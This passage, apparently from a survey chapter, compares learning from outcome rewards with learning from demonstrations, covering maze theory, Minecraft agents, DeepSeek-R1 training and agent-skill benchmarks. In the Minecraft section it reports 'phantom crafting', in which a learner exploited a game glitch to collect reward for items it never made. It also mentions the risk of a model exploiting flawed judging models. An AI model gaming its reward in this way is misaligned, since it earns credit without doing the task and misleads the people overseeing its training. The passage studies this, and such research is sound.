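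The rest comes from coverage. In the example, choosing C has the same effect after A as after B, so the learner can combine parts of different recordings. It can't do this in the maze, where only one route leads to each end. Recordings of random tries reach the right end once in 1,048,576 times, so the coverage constant, also called C, is 1,048,576 for the best policy. This makes the bound of little use for the maze, which is consistent with the other theorem.

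Step rewards wouldn't help much with a fixed set of recordings of random tries at the maze either. Even with a reward in each correct corridor, the best of 1,000 random tries would usually get only about ten turns right. The learner that succeeded after 11 tries, by contrast, could use each reward to decide where to go next.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that explore this way. They replaced C with *coverability*, the lowest value of C that any set of data could achieve for all the policies under consideration. When coverability is small, a learner with only the total reward needs roughly T times as many tries as one with step rewards. Coverability is large in the maze because a different policy leads to each end, and no set of data can visit all the ends often.

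Chen and colleagues also found tasks with only two steps where outcome supervision is exponentially worse than rewarding each step. The reward in these tasks depends in a particular way on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step can find a nearly optimal policy in about d²/ε² tries, while one that sees only the total reward needs a number of tries that grows exponentially with d.

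When a language model generates its own solution and is rewarded only for the final answer, it has access to all its steps, as in the comparison by Jia and colleagues. But if each token counts as an action, the state is the whole text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that covering the states then essentially means covering complete trajectories. The model's situation is then similar to the maze, unless it already produces good solutions reasonably often.

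Developers can also create step rewards by letting a policy continue many times from each state and recording how often it succeeds. The *advantage* of an action is the policy's expected result after taking it, minus its average result from that state. Jia and colleagues proved that a learner can use the advantages of any policy as step rewards and still arrive at the best policy, but using the expected results themselves can lead it to a worse one. Estimating advantages still requires some successes, and a policy that turns at random would find the reward only once in 524,288 tries after a correct first turn in the maze.

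### Copying the expert's computation

A recording of an expert's actions can also leave out the steps the expert used to choose each action. Ross and colleagues used a planning program as the expert for Super Mario Bros., but the learner received only the program's button presses. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained learners on the planning as well.

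In one task, the expert solves a maze with a search program that spreads out from each cell to its neighbours until it connects the start to the goal. Behavioural cloning trains a network to go straight from a picture of the maze to the next move. *Procedure cloning* writes out the search as a sequence and trains the network to predict each stage, followed by the move. When the network later acts by itself, it produces its own version of the search before choosing a move.

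Yang and colleagues found that learners that copied the expert's procedure did much better in new situations than those that copied only the actions, in navigation, simulated robot manipulation and games. A network that has learned which way to turn in familiar maze layouts can easily go wrong when the walls move, but one that has learned to search can work out a new route. The network that searches also doesn't need the expert's tools, such as a simulator for trying out moves in advance.

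The record of a computation can also contain a rule that the actions don't reveal. Suppose a planner on the five-by-five grid crosses out the centre cell before it looks for a route. A learner can tell from the planner's working, but not from the finished route, that the cell was ruled out. Developers can easily record this working when the expert is a program, but a human expert has to write it down and may leave out the same rules that people leave out of goals.

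## Minecraft: one goal taught by reward, by demonstration and by both

Researchers have used rewards, recorded demonstrations and both together to teach one long, complicated task in the video game Minecraft. Players explore a world made of blocks, which they can break, collect and build with. In the *diamond task*, a player starts with no possessions in a new, randomly generated world and has to get a diamond.

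The player first hits a tree to get logs, then turns the logs into planks, and the planks into sticks and a crafting table. With the table, the player can make a wooden pickaxe, which mines stone. The player uses the stone to make a better pickaxe, which mines iron ore, and a furnace, which smelts the ore into ingots. Three ingots and two sticks make an iron pickaxe, which the player needs to mine diamonds.

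The game enforces this order, so a learner could in principle discover the whole chain by trial and error. But the chain is long. Players act 20 times a second, and experienced ones usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to go one step further and make a diamond pickaxe. Researchers report progress by the same list of items whatever their teaching method, so readers can compare the methods unusually directly.

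### Reward, cloning and both

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained Minecraft agents by reward, by demonstration and by both. The agents used a mouse and keyboard as a person would. To design the reward, the researchers worked backwards from the diamond pickaxe, adding a reward for everything it required until they had a list of 15 items, so the reward already included the chain of prerequisites.

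With this reward and no human data, the program never learned to collect logs reliably. Breaking a log takes 60 "attack" actions in a row, and a program that randomly attacks half the time will do that about once in a billion billion tries. Milestone rewards divide a long search into shorter ones, but here even the search for the first milestone was too long.

Baker and colleagues collected about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web to use as demonstrations. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their actions. They used these recordings to train a network to work out each action from the images before and after it, which is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. They estimate that about $2,000 worth of recorded play would have been enough. They then used the network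 to label the web videos with actions, and trained a policy on the labelled videos by behavioural cloning.

The cloned policy could chop down trees and make planks, and it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. It got no further along the chain. After more cloning on recordings of people building a simple house, the policy made wooden and stone tools and raided villages more often.

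The best results came from combining the methods:

| Training | How far it got |
|---|---|
| Reward only | Occasional sticks, from breaking leaves |
| Cloning web videos | Crafting tables |
| Cloning web videos, then reward | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Cloning web videos, more cloning on videos of the early game, then reward | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |

People who were asked to make a diamond pickaxe got diamonds in 15% of episodes and the pickaxe in 12%. They had 20 minutes per episode, while the program had ten. But the program had practised for about 1.4 million episodes, which would take a person 27 years of nonstop play.

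During this practice, Baker and colleagues penalised the policy for moving away from the behaviour it had cloned. Without the penalty, the policy never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The researchers think it forgot the later skills while still learning the early ones, before the later ones had earned any reward.

The recordings also helped where the reward was misleading. Once the player has made a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn the reward for stone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the player needs a table again to make the stone pickaxe, so picking up the table before digging is better. The trained program learned to go back to tables it had placed.

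The penalty for departing from human behaviour shrank to about 14% of its original weight by the end of training. Baker and colleagues reduced it so that the program could eventually maximise the reward, however different its behaviour became. The program did drop some habits the researchers had expected to be useful. For example, it rarely burned coal in the furnace and sometimes burned its old wooden pickaxes instead. That does no harm in Minecraft, but the same schedule would also let the program drop a human habit that mattered for reasons the reward did not cover.

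### Earning the reward without the item

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes a fault called *phantom crafting* that appeared in this project. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The player spends no materials and can't use the item, but the reward program counted it as a success.

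The learner found this trick and collected the reward for a crafting table without having a table, so it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe. This happened when reinforcement learning started from the policy cloned on general web videos, but not when that policy had also been trained on the extra early-game videos. The researchers hypothesize that the extra videos made proper crafting much more likely from the start, so the learner discovered the later rewards that real tools lead to and the trick, which cut off all of those rewards, was no longer worth using.

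Dharna and colleagues report that phantom crafting was probably the main reason training from the general policy failed even at the requirements for a pickaxe. This doesn't fit the published results, in which the same method got as far as iron ore and furnaces. The account may describe an earlier version of the experiment. It does come from people close to the work, since Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers.

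The game helped to correct the faulty reward here, because a learner can't use a fake table for the next step. The last item on a list has no next step, so a learner that found a way to fake it would have no reason to stop.

### Diamonds without human recordings

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto introduced DreamerV3 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a specially designed series of easier tasks. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and improves its policy by practising inside these predictions. Ten copies each played for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours, and every copy found at least one diamond. By the end of training, the program still found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

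The researchers built some of their own knowledge of the task into the rewards. In each episode, the learner received 1 point the first time it obtained each of these 12 items: log, plank, stick, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone (the stone that players mine), stone pickaxe, iron ore, furnace, iron ingot, iron pickaxe and diamond. It also gained 0.01 points for each heart of health it recovered and lost 0.01 for each heart it lost. Minecraft has more than 400 items, so the rewards identified the 3% or so that were worth obtaining. They didn't specify quantities, so the learner had to discover that one ingot isn't enough for an iron pickaxe.

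The program also received a record of the largest number of each item it had held at once since the episode began. This record showed which milestones it had already reached. The walker in the corridor needed the same kind of memory to visit two places in order.

Finally, the researchers made the controls easier. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action instead of dragging materials around a menu, and it could break blocks faster. Hafner and colleagues explain that they sped up block breaking because a policy that acts partly at random would struggle to hold a key down for long. These changes shorten the search between milestones, where OpenAI's program had failed when it learned from reward alone.

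DreamerV3's easier controls seem to explain much of the difference between the two projects. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 5.1 points with DreamerV3's controls and rewards, while the close relative of PPO that OpenAI used with a mouse and keyboard could hardly collect logs. The learning method mattered too. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points, and none of the three other algorithms tested under the same conditions ever found a diamond.

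### Human recordings without practice

Dreamer 4 learned from recordings, without playing the real game during training. Robots often have to learn this way, because it can be dangerous to let a half-trained robot experiment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of OpenAI's recordings of paid players, including their key presses. They trained a world model on the recordings, then a policy to imitate the players. They then trained the policy further inside the world model, using a reward also learned from the recordings.

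The researchers labelled parts of the recordings with one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and gave the policy the label as an input. When they tested the policy in the real game, they prompted it with these tasks in a fixed sequence of 25 entries, starting with ten logs and ending with diamonds. The sequence included making a new crafting table three times, so the policy didn't need to carry one.

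They also trained some policies without the labels, which shows how much the prompts helped. The table gives the percentage of 60-minute episodes in which each policy got an item.

| Training | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, no prompts | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, with prompts | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| World model and cloning, no prompts | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| World model and cloning, with prompts | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
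| Dreamer 4 (as above, plus practice inside the world model) | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

A recording leaves out the purpose of each action, so a policy trained without labels has to infer from the screen what the player was trying to do. The labels supply that purpose, and the prompts supply the order of the steps. Together they made a very large difference, even though the recordings already showed people following those steps. Training with reward had little effect on stone pickaxes, which the policy could already make, but it nearly doubled the success rate for iron pickaxes and produced the only diamonds.

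### Learning the key presses from generated video

Mirror, which researchers at MIT introduced in October 2026, separates knowing what to do from knowing which keys to press. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, describe a cycle with three steps:

1. A *video planner* looks at the game so far and generates a short video of what a skilled player would see next.
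2. A second network guesses which actions would make the game look like that video. The program adds some random variation and carries out the actions.
3. The second network trains on the result, learning to predict the actions from the change that they actually caused.

Even a failed attempt correctly shows what some action does, much as hindsight relabelling treats an attempt that missed its goal as a success at reaching a different one. If the program gets stuck, for example because it has never broken a block, the planner keeps proposing a video of the block breaking until the random variation happens to produce the right action. The learner in the 20-fork maze was in a similar position when it had a recording of the corridors but not the turns.

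The planner is a 14-billion-parameter video model from NVIDIA, which Ryu and colleagues trained further on 2,946 hours of OpenAI's Minecraft videos. It is never given the players' key presses. In their main experiment, the second network wasn't given them either, and there was no reward. After 140 hours of its own play, Mirror's success rate was 72.7% for stone pickaxes and 15.6% for iron ones. DreamerV3's rate for iron pickaxes was only 1.7% after the same amount of play, even though it had rewards and easier controls. However, the two systems were matched only on hours of play, because DreamerV3 had no human videos.

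This version of Mirror didn't find diamonds. Its mistakes took it into situations that human players rarely get into, so the planner had few examples of how to get out of them. The kart that cloned a person's laps fell off the track for much the same reason.

Ryu and colleagues also tested the second network with a better planner. They ran OpenAI's trained program in a copy of the game and showed Mirror what that program would see next, but not its actions. Mirror then found its first diamonds after about 80 hours of play. This suggests that the planner's knowledge of the task limited Mirror more than Mirror's ability to learn the controls did.

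They also trained a version of the second network on about 3,000 hours of human play with the key presses included. Without any practice in the game, this version got a diamond in 5.5% of episodes, compared with 0.7% for Dreamer 4. The 5.5% comes from seven successes in 128 episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Even 2% would be well above Dreamer 4's rate, which was measured over 1,000 episodes.

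Both versions of Mirror depend on hand-written rules for the diamond task, which check the player's inventory and health and whether a menu is open, then choose a written subgoal for the video planner. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that the video planner could not manage an hour-long task without this help. They had to write their own rules because the Dreamer 4 paper doesn't explain what makes its program move on to the next prompt. Some of Mirror's advantage over Dreamer 4 may therefore come from better rules for choosing subgoals.

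### Who supplied the order of the steps

In every one of these systems, people supplied the steps in some form:

| System | Source of the steps | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reward only | Researchers' list of 15 rewarded items | None |
| OpenAI, cloning web videos | Players in the videos | None |
| OpenAI, cloning then reward | Players, and the list of 15 rewarded items | Almost 20% |
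| DreamerV3 | Researchers' list of 12 rewarded items | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | Players, and researchers' sequence of 25 prompts | 0.7% |
| Mirror, trained on key presses | Players, and researchers' rules for choosing subgoals | 5.5% |
| Mirror, trained on its own play | Players, and researchers' rules for choosing subgoals | None |

The results show how much people's knowledge of the steps helps, and that a program can still fail when it has that knowledge. None of the programs learned from a reward for the diamond alone, so the results don't show whether a learner could discover the steps from the goal, as the simulated robot arm did with the peg and the hole.

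The percentages are also hard to compare directly, because the conditions differed:

| System | Controls | Length of episode | After the player dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with reward | Mouse and keyboard | 10 minutes | Play continues |
| DreamerV3 | One-step crafting, faster mining | 30 minutes | Episode ends |
| Dreamer 4 | Mouse and keyboard | 60 minutes | Play continues |
| Mirror | Mouse and keyboard | 60 minutes | Play continues |

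Mirror's longer episodes gave it more time than DreamerV3 to find a diamond, and continuing after death gave it another chance. However, Ryu and colleagues report that Mirror keeps a large lead in iron pickaxes when its episodes last 30 minutes and end at the first death. OpenAI's 2022 program had the least time and still found diamonds most often, which makes its result look even stronger, but it had practised for about 230,000 hours, over 1,600 times as long as Mirror.

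### A "beautiful" waterfall

A program can easily check whether a player has a diamond. BASALT, another set of Minecraft tasks, has goals that are deliberately hard to check. In one task, the player must make a "beautiful" waterfall with a bucket of water, then take an attractive picture of it from a good spot. The game responds the same way to an ugly waterfall, so a learner can't find out by trial and error what people find beautiful, and nobody has a formula for beauty that could serve as a reward.

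Demonstrations are more useful for these tasks. Ryu and colleagues trained Mirror's planner on videos of people doing each task, and the second network learned the controls from five hours of its own play. The tasks take only three to five minutes, so Mirror didn't need the hand-written subgoals. The table compares its success rates with those of earlier systems, including KAIROS, which uses inverse reinforcement learning, and GoUp, which follows scripts its programmers wrote.

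| Task | Mirror | Cloning | KAIROS | GoUp | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 82% | 27% | 27% | 36% | 95% |
| Make a waterfall | 36% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Build an animal pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| Build a village house | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Every program's score matches a whole number of successes out of 11, so each may come from very few attempts. The success rate also doesn't measure how beautiful the waterfalls were, though Ryu and colleagues describe them as varied and similar to the ones people made.

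The cloned policy and KAIROS both had recordings that included the players' actions, but they drifted into unfamiliar situations on tasks with several steps. GoUp's scripted program sometimes froze when it was submerged after placing the water, while Mirror swam out as human players do. No learning system built a pen or a house, but GoUp built the house in 91% of attempts because its programmers had written out the actions in advance.

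## Language models given the outcome or the procedure

None of the Minecraft programs learned from a reward for the diamond alone, but language models have improved greatly at mathematics with a reward for little more than a correct final answer. Developers can also give a model the procedure, either as worked solutions during training or as written instructions that it reads while doing a task.

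### Rewarding the answer

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, starting from a model that had only been pre-trained. They gave it problems without worked solutions, in subjects such as mathematics and coding where a program can check the answer. Half of the reward was for a correct answer, and half was for putting the reasoning between two markers, regardless of the reasoning's content.

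Each round of training went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions.
2. A program gave each response a reward r.
3. For each response, the program calculated A = (r − m)/s, where m is the average reward for the 16 responses to that question and s is their standard deviation.
4. Training made responses with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable, with a small penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model.

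Suppose all 16 responses use the markers correctly and four have the right answer. Those four then get an A of about 1.7, and the other 12 get about −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, every response gets an A of zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. Like the learner in the 20-fork maze, the model has to succeed sometimes before the reward can help.

Over 10,400 rounds of training and about 5.3 million responses, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses became much longer. It checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more.

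Guo and colleagues left out worked solutions on purpose. They argue that solutions written by people often omit the checking and rethinking that led to them, so a model that copies them may not learn to do either.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. The program that gave the rewards checked only the answer and the markers, so the model lost no reward for muddled writing or for mixing languages.

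### What the example solutions restored

To fix these problems, Guo and colleagues trained a second model, R1, from the same starting point. They first fine-tuned it on thousands of example solutions in a readable, conversational style. During reinforcement learning, they added a reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language.

This language reward slightly reduced the model's performance. Mixing languages therefore seems to have helped a little, so a reward for answers alone would not have discouraged it. The researchers could add the missing rule because they had seen R1-Zero mix languages.

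They then fine-tuned the model again on its own best responses, mixed with material on other subjects. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that this data contained about 800,000 samples. A last stage of reinforcement learning added rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. The researchers used these rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit flaws in the judging models.

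The table shows scores on two mathematics competitions, a test of following instructions, and a test of how often a judge prefers the model's responses.

| Model | AIME | Chinese olympiad | Following instructions | Preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the example solutions | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
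| R1 after the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

After training on the example solutions, R1 was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions but much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker mathematics to the small number of examples. R1 caught up on the AIME with later training, but its final version still scored nine points below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad.

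### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose rules changed after training. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Under the rules given in the prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

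The table shows performance under the changed rules, as a percentage of games solved or steps taken correctly.

| Task | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from descriptions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning made the models worse at every task, and almost useless at navigation. Every training example followed the old rule, so the models could fit the examples without using the rule in the prompt. Training by reward didn't include the new rules either, so it can't have taught the models that rules change. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses and so interferes less with the model's existing abilities, including its ability to use the prompt.

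The paper's title overstates the contrast, because reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned model. Chu and colleagues found that the model needed this fine-tuning to produce answers in a stable format. During reinforcement learning, the model could also revise its answer after a message from the checking program, and allowing more revisions improved its results under new rules. A follow-up, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), tries to narrow the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples.

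### New abilities or better odds

A higher score after training doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 80% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 5% to 40%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

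Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and problems with images. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

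A model given many attempts might guess the right answer, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest problems. The original model had solved 25 school mathematics questions that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. They also found that the original model could already produce the kind of reasoning that the trained models used. By contrast, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model extended the range of problems a model could solve.

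These results suggest that a reward for answers mainly selects among procedures the model already has, while demonstrations can add new ones. How much this matters depends on what counts as having an ability. A student who gives 128 answers, only one of them correct, and can't tell which it is would fail an exam. Raising the chance of a correct answer from one in 20 to four in five gives people who can't check answers most of what they need. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution, but they point out that 128 or even 1,024 attempts are practical.

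Their models were small and trained with methods from early 2025. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with several rounds of interaction might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side in the debate, at least for training with a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones.

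The order of problems could matter because R1-Zero's method teaches a model nothing from a problem it fails in all 16 attempts. Practice on easier problems may raise the model's success rate on a hard problem to one in 16, and then it can learn from that problem directly. A series of such steps could lead to solutions that the original model would practically never have produced, even though each step only selects among responses the model can already give. Milestone rewards shorten a search in much the same way.

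### Habits a model brings to training

The same training can have very different effects on two models of the same size. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about three billion parameters each on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Alibaba's Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Meta's Llama 30%.

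Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working, which Llama rarely did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the habit appears in some successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

To test this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on example solutions with these habits before repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. Examples that reached the wrong answer worked as well as correct ones, as long as they included the habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so the improvement didn't come from writing more alone.

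An example with a wrong solution can still show the model how to check a result and try again, and the reward then teaches it which attempts succeed. When the examples included checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target, training led the model to check and backtrack more often and to use the other two habits, which were less useful for the game, less often.

Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. The model could drop the comments because the reward didn't depend on them.

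### Procedures already in the training text

R1-Zero was given no worked solutions during reinforcement learning, but its starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already been trained on many. That model was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a large amount of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained many examples of reasoning, which allowed the model to generate plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then reinforce. Some of the web pages in the pre-training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

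R1-Zero's success therefore doesn't show that a learner can work out how to do mathematics from the answers alone. The simulated robot arm that learned to put a peg in a hole is a much better example of a learner finding the steps itself, because it started with no experience of the task.

Gandhi and colleagues directly tested the effect of earlier training text. They took two sets of mathematical documents, one rich in the four habits and one with almost none, and had another model rewrite both in the same question-and-answer format. They trained one copy of Llama on each set, using 8.3 million tokens, and then trained both copies on Countdown by reinforcement learning. The copy trained on examples of checking and backtracking caught up with Qwen, while the other improved little. Model spec midtraining teaches a model reasons for good conduct at the same stage of training.

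Both copies had been through Llama's ordinary pre-training, so even the second had been trained on many human solutions. To find out what a reward for answers can teach by itself, researchers would need a language model that had never been trained on worked solutions, and it might solve too few problems for the reward to have any effect.

### Procedures as written instructions

A model can also read a procedure when it needs one, without further training. An *agent skill* is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples. The model opens the folder through a *harness*, the program that connects the model to files and tools.

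*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks, such as analysing laboratory data or detecting network intrusions. Most of the tasks would take a specialist over an hour. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with skills chosen by experts and three times without them, and a program checked the results.

Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models learn more about programming and mathematics in training. On the intrusion task, success rose from 0% to 81.5%.

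The average may overstate how much skills help in general, because the researchers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also didn't compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length.

### Skills that models write themselves

For three combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills and then attempt the task with only those. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate compared with using no skills.

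| Harness and model | Experts' skills | The agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Some of the agents' skills were wrong but stated with confidence. In other cases, the agent never opened the files it had written, or writing them took effort it needed for the task.

Agents write better skills if they have tried the work first. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, turned records of five earlier attempts into a skill and tested it on matched tasks. Codex's success rate on SkillsBench tasks rose from 51% to 73% with skills based on five successful attempts, but fell to 45% with skills based on five failures. Some of the gain may come from solutions that carried over directly to the matched tasks.

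Skills also worked better when the model writing them knew which attempts had succeeded. In a test with command-line tasks, Gemini CLI succeeded 50% of the time without skills. Skills based on three successful and two failed attempts raised this to 75% when the attempts were labelled as successes or failures, but lowered it to 40% when they weren't.

### Steadier work, few new facts

Jiang and colleagues also used a language model to classify, from the records, how the skill affected each attempt. In 65.7% of cases, the skill worked mainly by giving the agent a reliable procedure, such as an order of steps, a sequence of tools or a list of checks. In 4.5%, it mainly supplied facts that the agent lacked.

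The types of error changed accordingly. Failures to set up the software environment fell from 5.3% of attempts to 0.2%, and output format mistakes fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the underlying algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. Across all mixtures of successful and failed source attempts, the skills raised the success rate only from 59.1% to 61.9%.

These skills contained few new facts, which isn't surprising since they came from agents' own attempts. Skills written by experts probably contain more. For one SkillsBench task, counting the days on which rivers flooded, the experts' skills include the web address of the official flood levels and code for counting the days.

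Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) use this example in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* to argue that the skills in SkillsBench come close to giving away the solutions. They made the test more realistic in stages. Agents had to choose from several skills, then search a collection of about 34,000, and finally manage without the skills meant for the task. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 of the tasks.

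| Skills available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Experts' skills, with an instruction to read them all | 55.4% |
| Experts' skills, which the agent can choose to read | 51.2% |
| Experts' skills mixed with others | 43.5% |
| A search of the collection, including the experts' skills | 40.1% |
| A search of the collection without the experts' skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Most of the benefit disappeared even though the right skills were still available. When the agent could choose which skills to read, it read all the experts' skills in only 49% of attempts, and in 31% when other skills were mixed in. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse than with no skills, because unsuitable instructions misled them.

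Agents can recover some of the loss by adapting the skills they find to the task. On a separate set of command-line tasks with no skills written for them, searching for skills and adapting them raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

### When a procedure does harm

Even skills written by experts reduced success on 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench. Typically, the skill gave one correct method but no guidance on when to use it or what to do if it was too slow, and the agent followed it instead of a simpler method that would have worked.

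Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, collected 307 cases in which a skill seemed to be at fault. They compared an attempt using the suspected skill with an attempt at the same task using either no skill or a similar one. In 125 cases, only the attempt with the suspected skill failed. In the other 182, both attempts succeeded, but the one with the suspected skill took more time and tokens, and more than twice as much of at least one of them. The researchers searched for such cases, so the figures don't show how common they are.

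The harmful skills were usually on the right subject. In 86 of the 125 failures, the agent got a required part of the task wrong or left it out, for example by using the output format in the skill instead of the one in the request. In 114 of the expensive successes, the agent followed too much procedure, most often by doing unnecessary checks. For example, a skill may recommend running every test before finishing, and an agent may then run them all after changing one line.

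Like a recording, a written procedure that gives no reasons can leave the reader unable to tell which steps the present task needs.

### How much detail to give

More detailed instructions don't reliably help. In SkillsBench, scores rose 19.0 points on tasks with compact skills and 21.5 on tasks with standard-length skills, but only 0.7 on tasks with the most comprehensive skills. However, each length was tested on different tasks, and harder tasks may have needed longer instructions.

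Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, avoided this problem by rewriting the same skills in several ways for 30 tasks. One version gave principles and decision rules, and another gave a detailed checklist. Two versions in between described the procedure, one with a short worked example and one without.

| Comparison | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
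|---|---|---|
| Any version of the skill, compared with none | +26.7 to +36.0 | +18.0 to +26.0 |
| Checklist, compared with principles | +0.7 | −6.7 |
| Worked example, compared with no example | +0.7 | +1.3 |

Having a skill made a large difference, but the form of the instructions did not clearly matter. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points, so smaller effects are possible in either direction. These models could apparently work out the steps from the principles. The checklist might matter more for a weaker model, or for a task where the steps don't follow from any principle.

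### Doing the task the way someone wants

Checking only the result can miss much of what a skill changes. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 published skills. For each task, a language model gave one score for achieving the goal and another for following the skill's instructions, such as which software library to use or how to name files.

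With the skill, Claude Opus 4.8's score for achieving the goal rose from 93.3 to 97.5 out of 100, and its score for following instructions rose from 59.8 to 88.0. Without the skill, it usually achieved the goal, but not in the way the skill's author wanted.

Some of this gain is built into the test, because an agent can't be expected to follow instructions it hasn't seen. The researchers also work for Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills. Still, the low score without the skill shows how many conventions even a strong model couldn't guess, many of them unenforced rules. A skill can state such requirements, which the assistants in *Implicit Intelligence* had to infer from the situation.

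### Whether newer models need skills less

The evidence on newer models is mixed. The table compares the gains from skills for successive versions of the same model line. The SkillsBench figures are percentage-point gains in success rate, all measured in the OpenHands harness. The figures from Shaposhnikov and colleagues are point gains on an overall score that combines achieving the goal with following instructions.

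| Study | Older model | Newer model |
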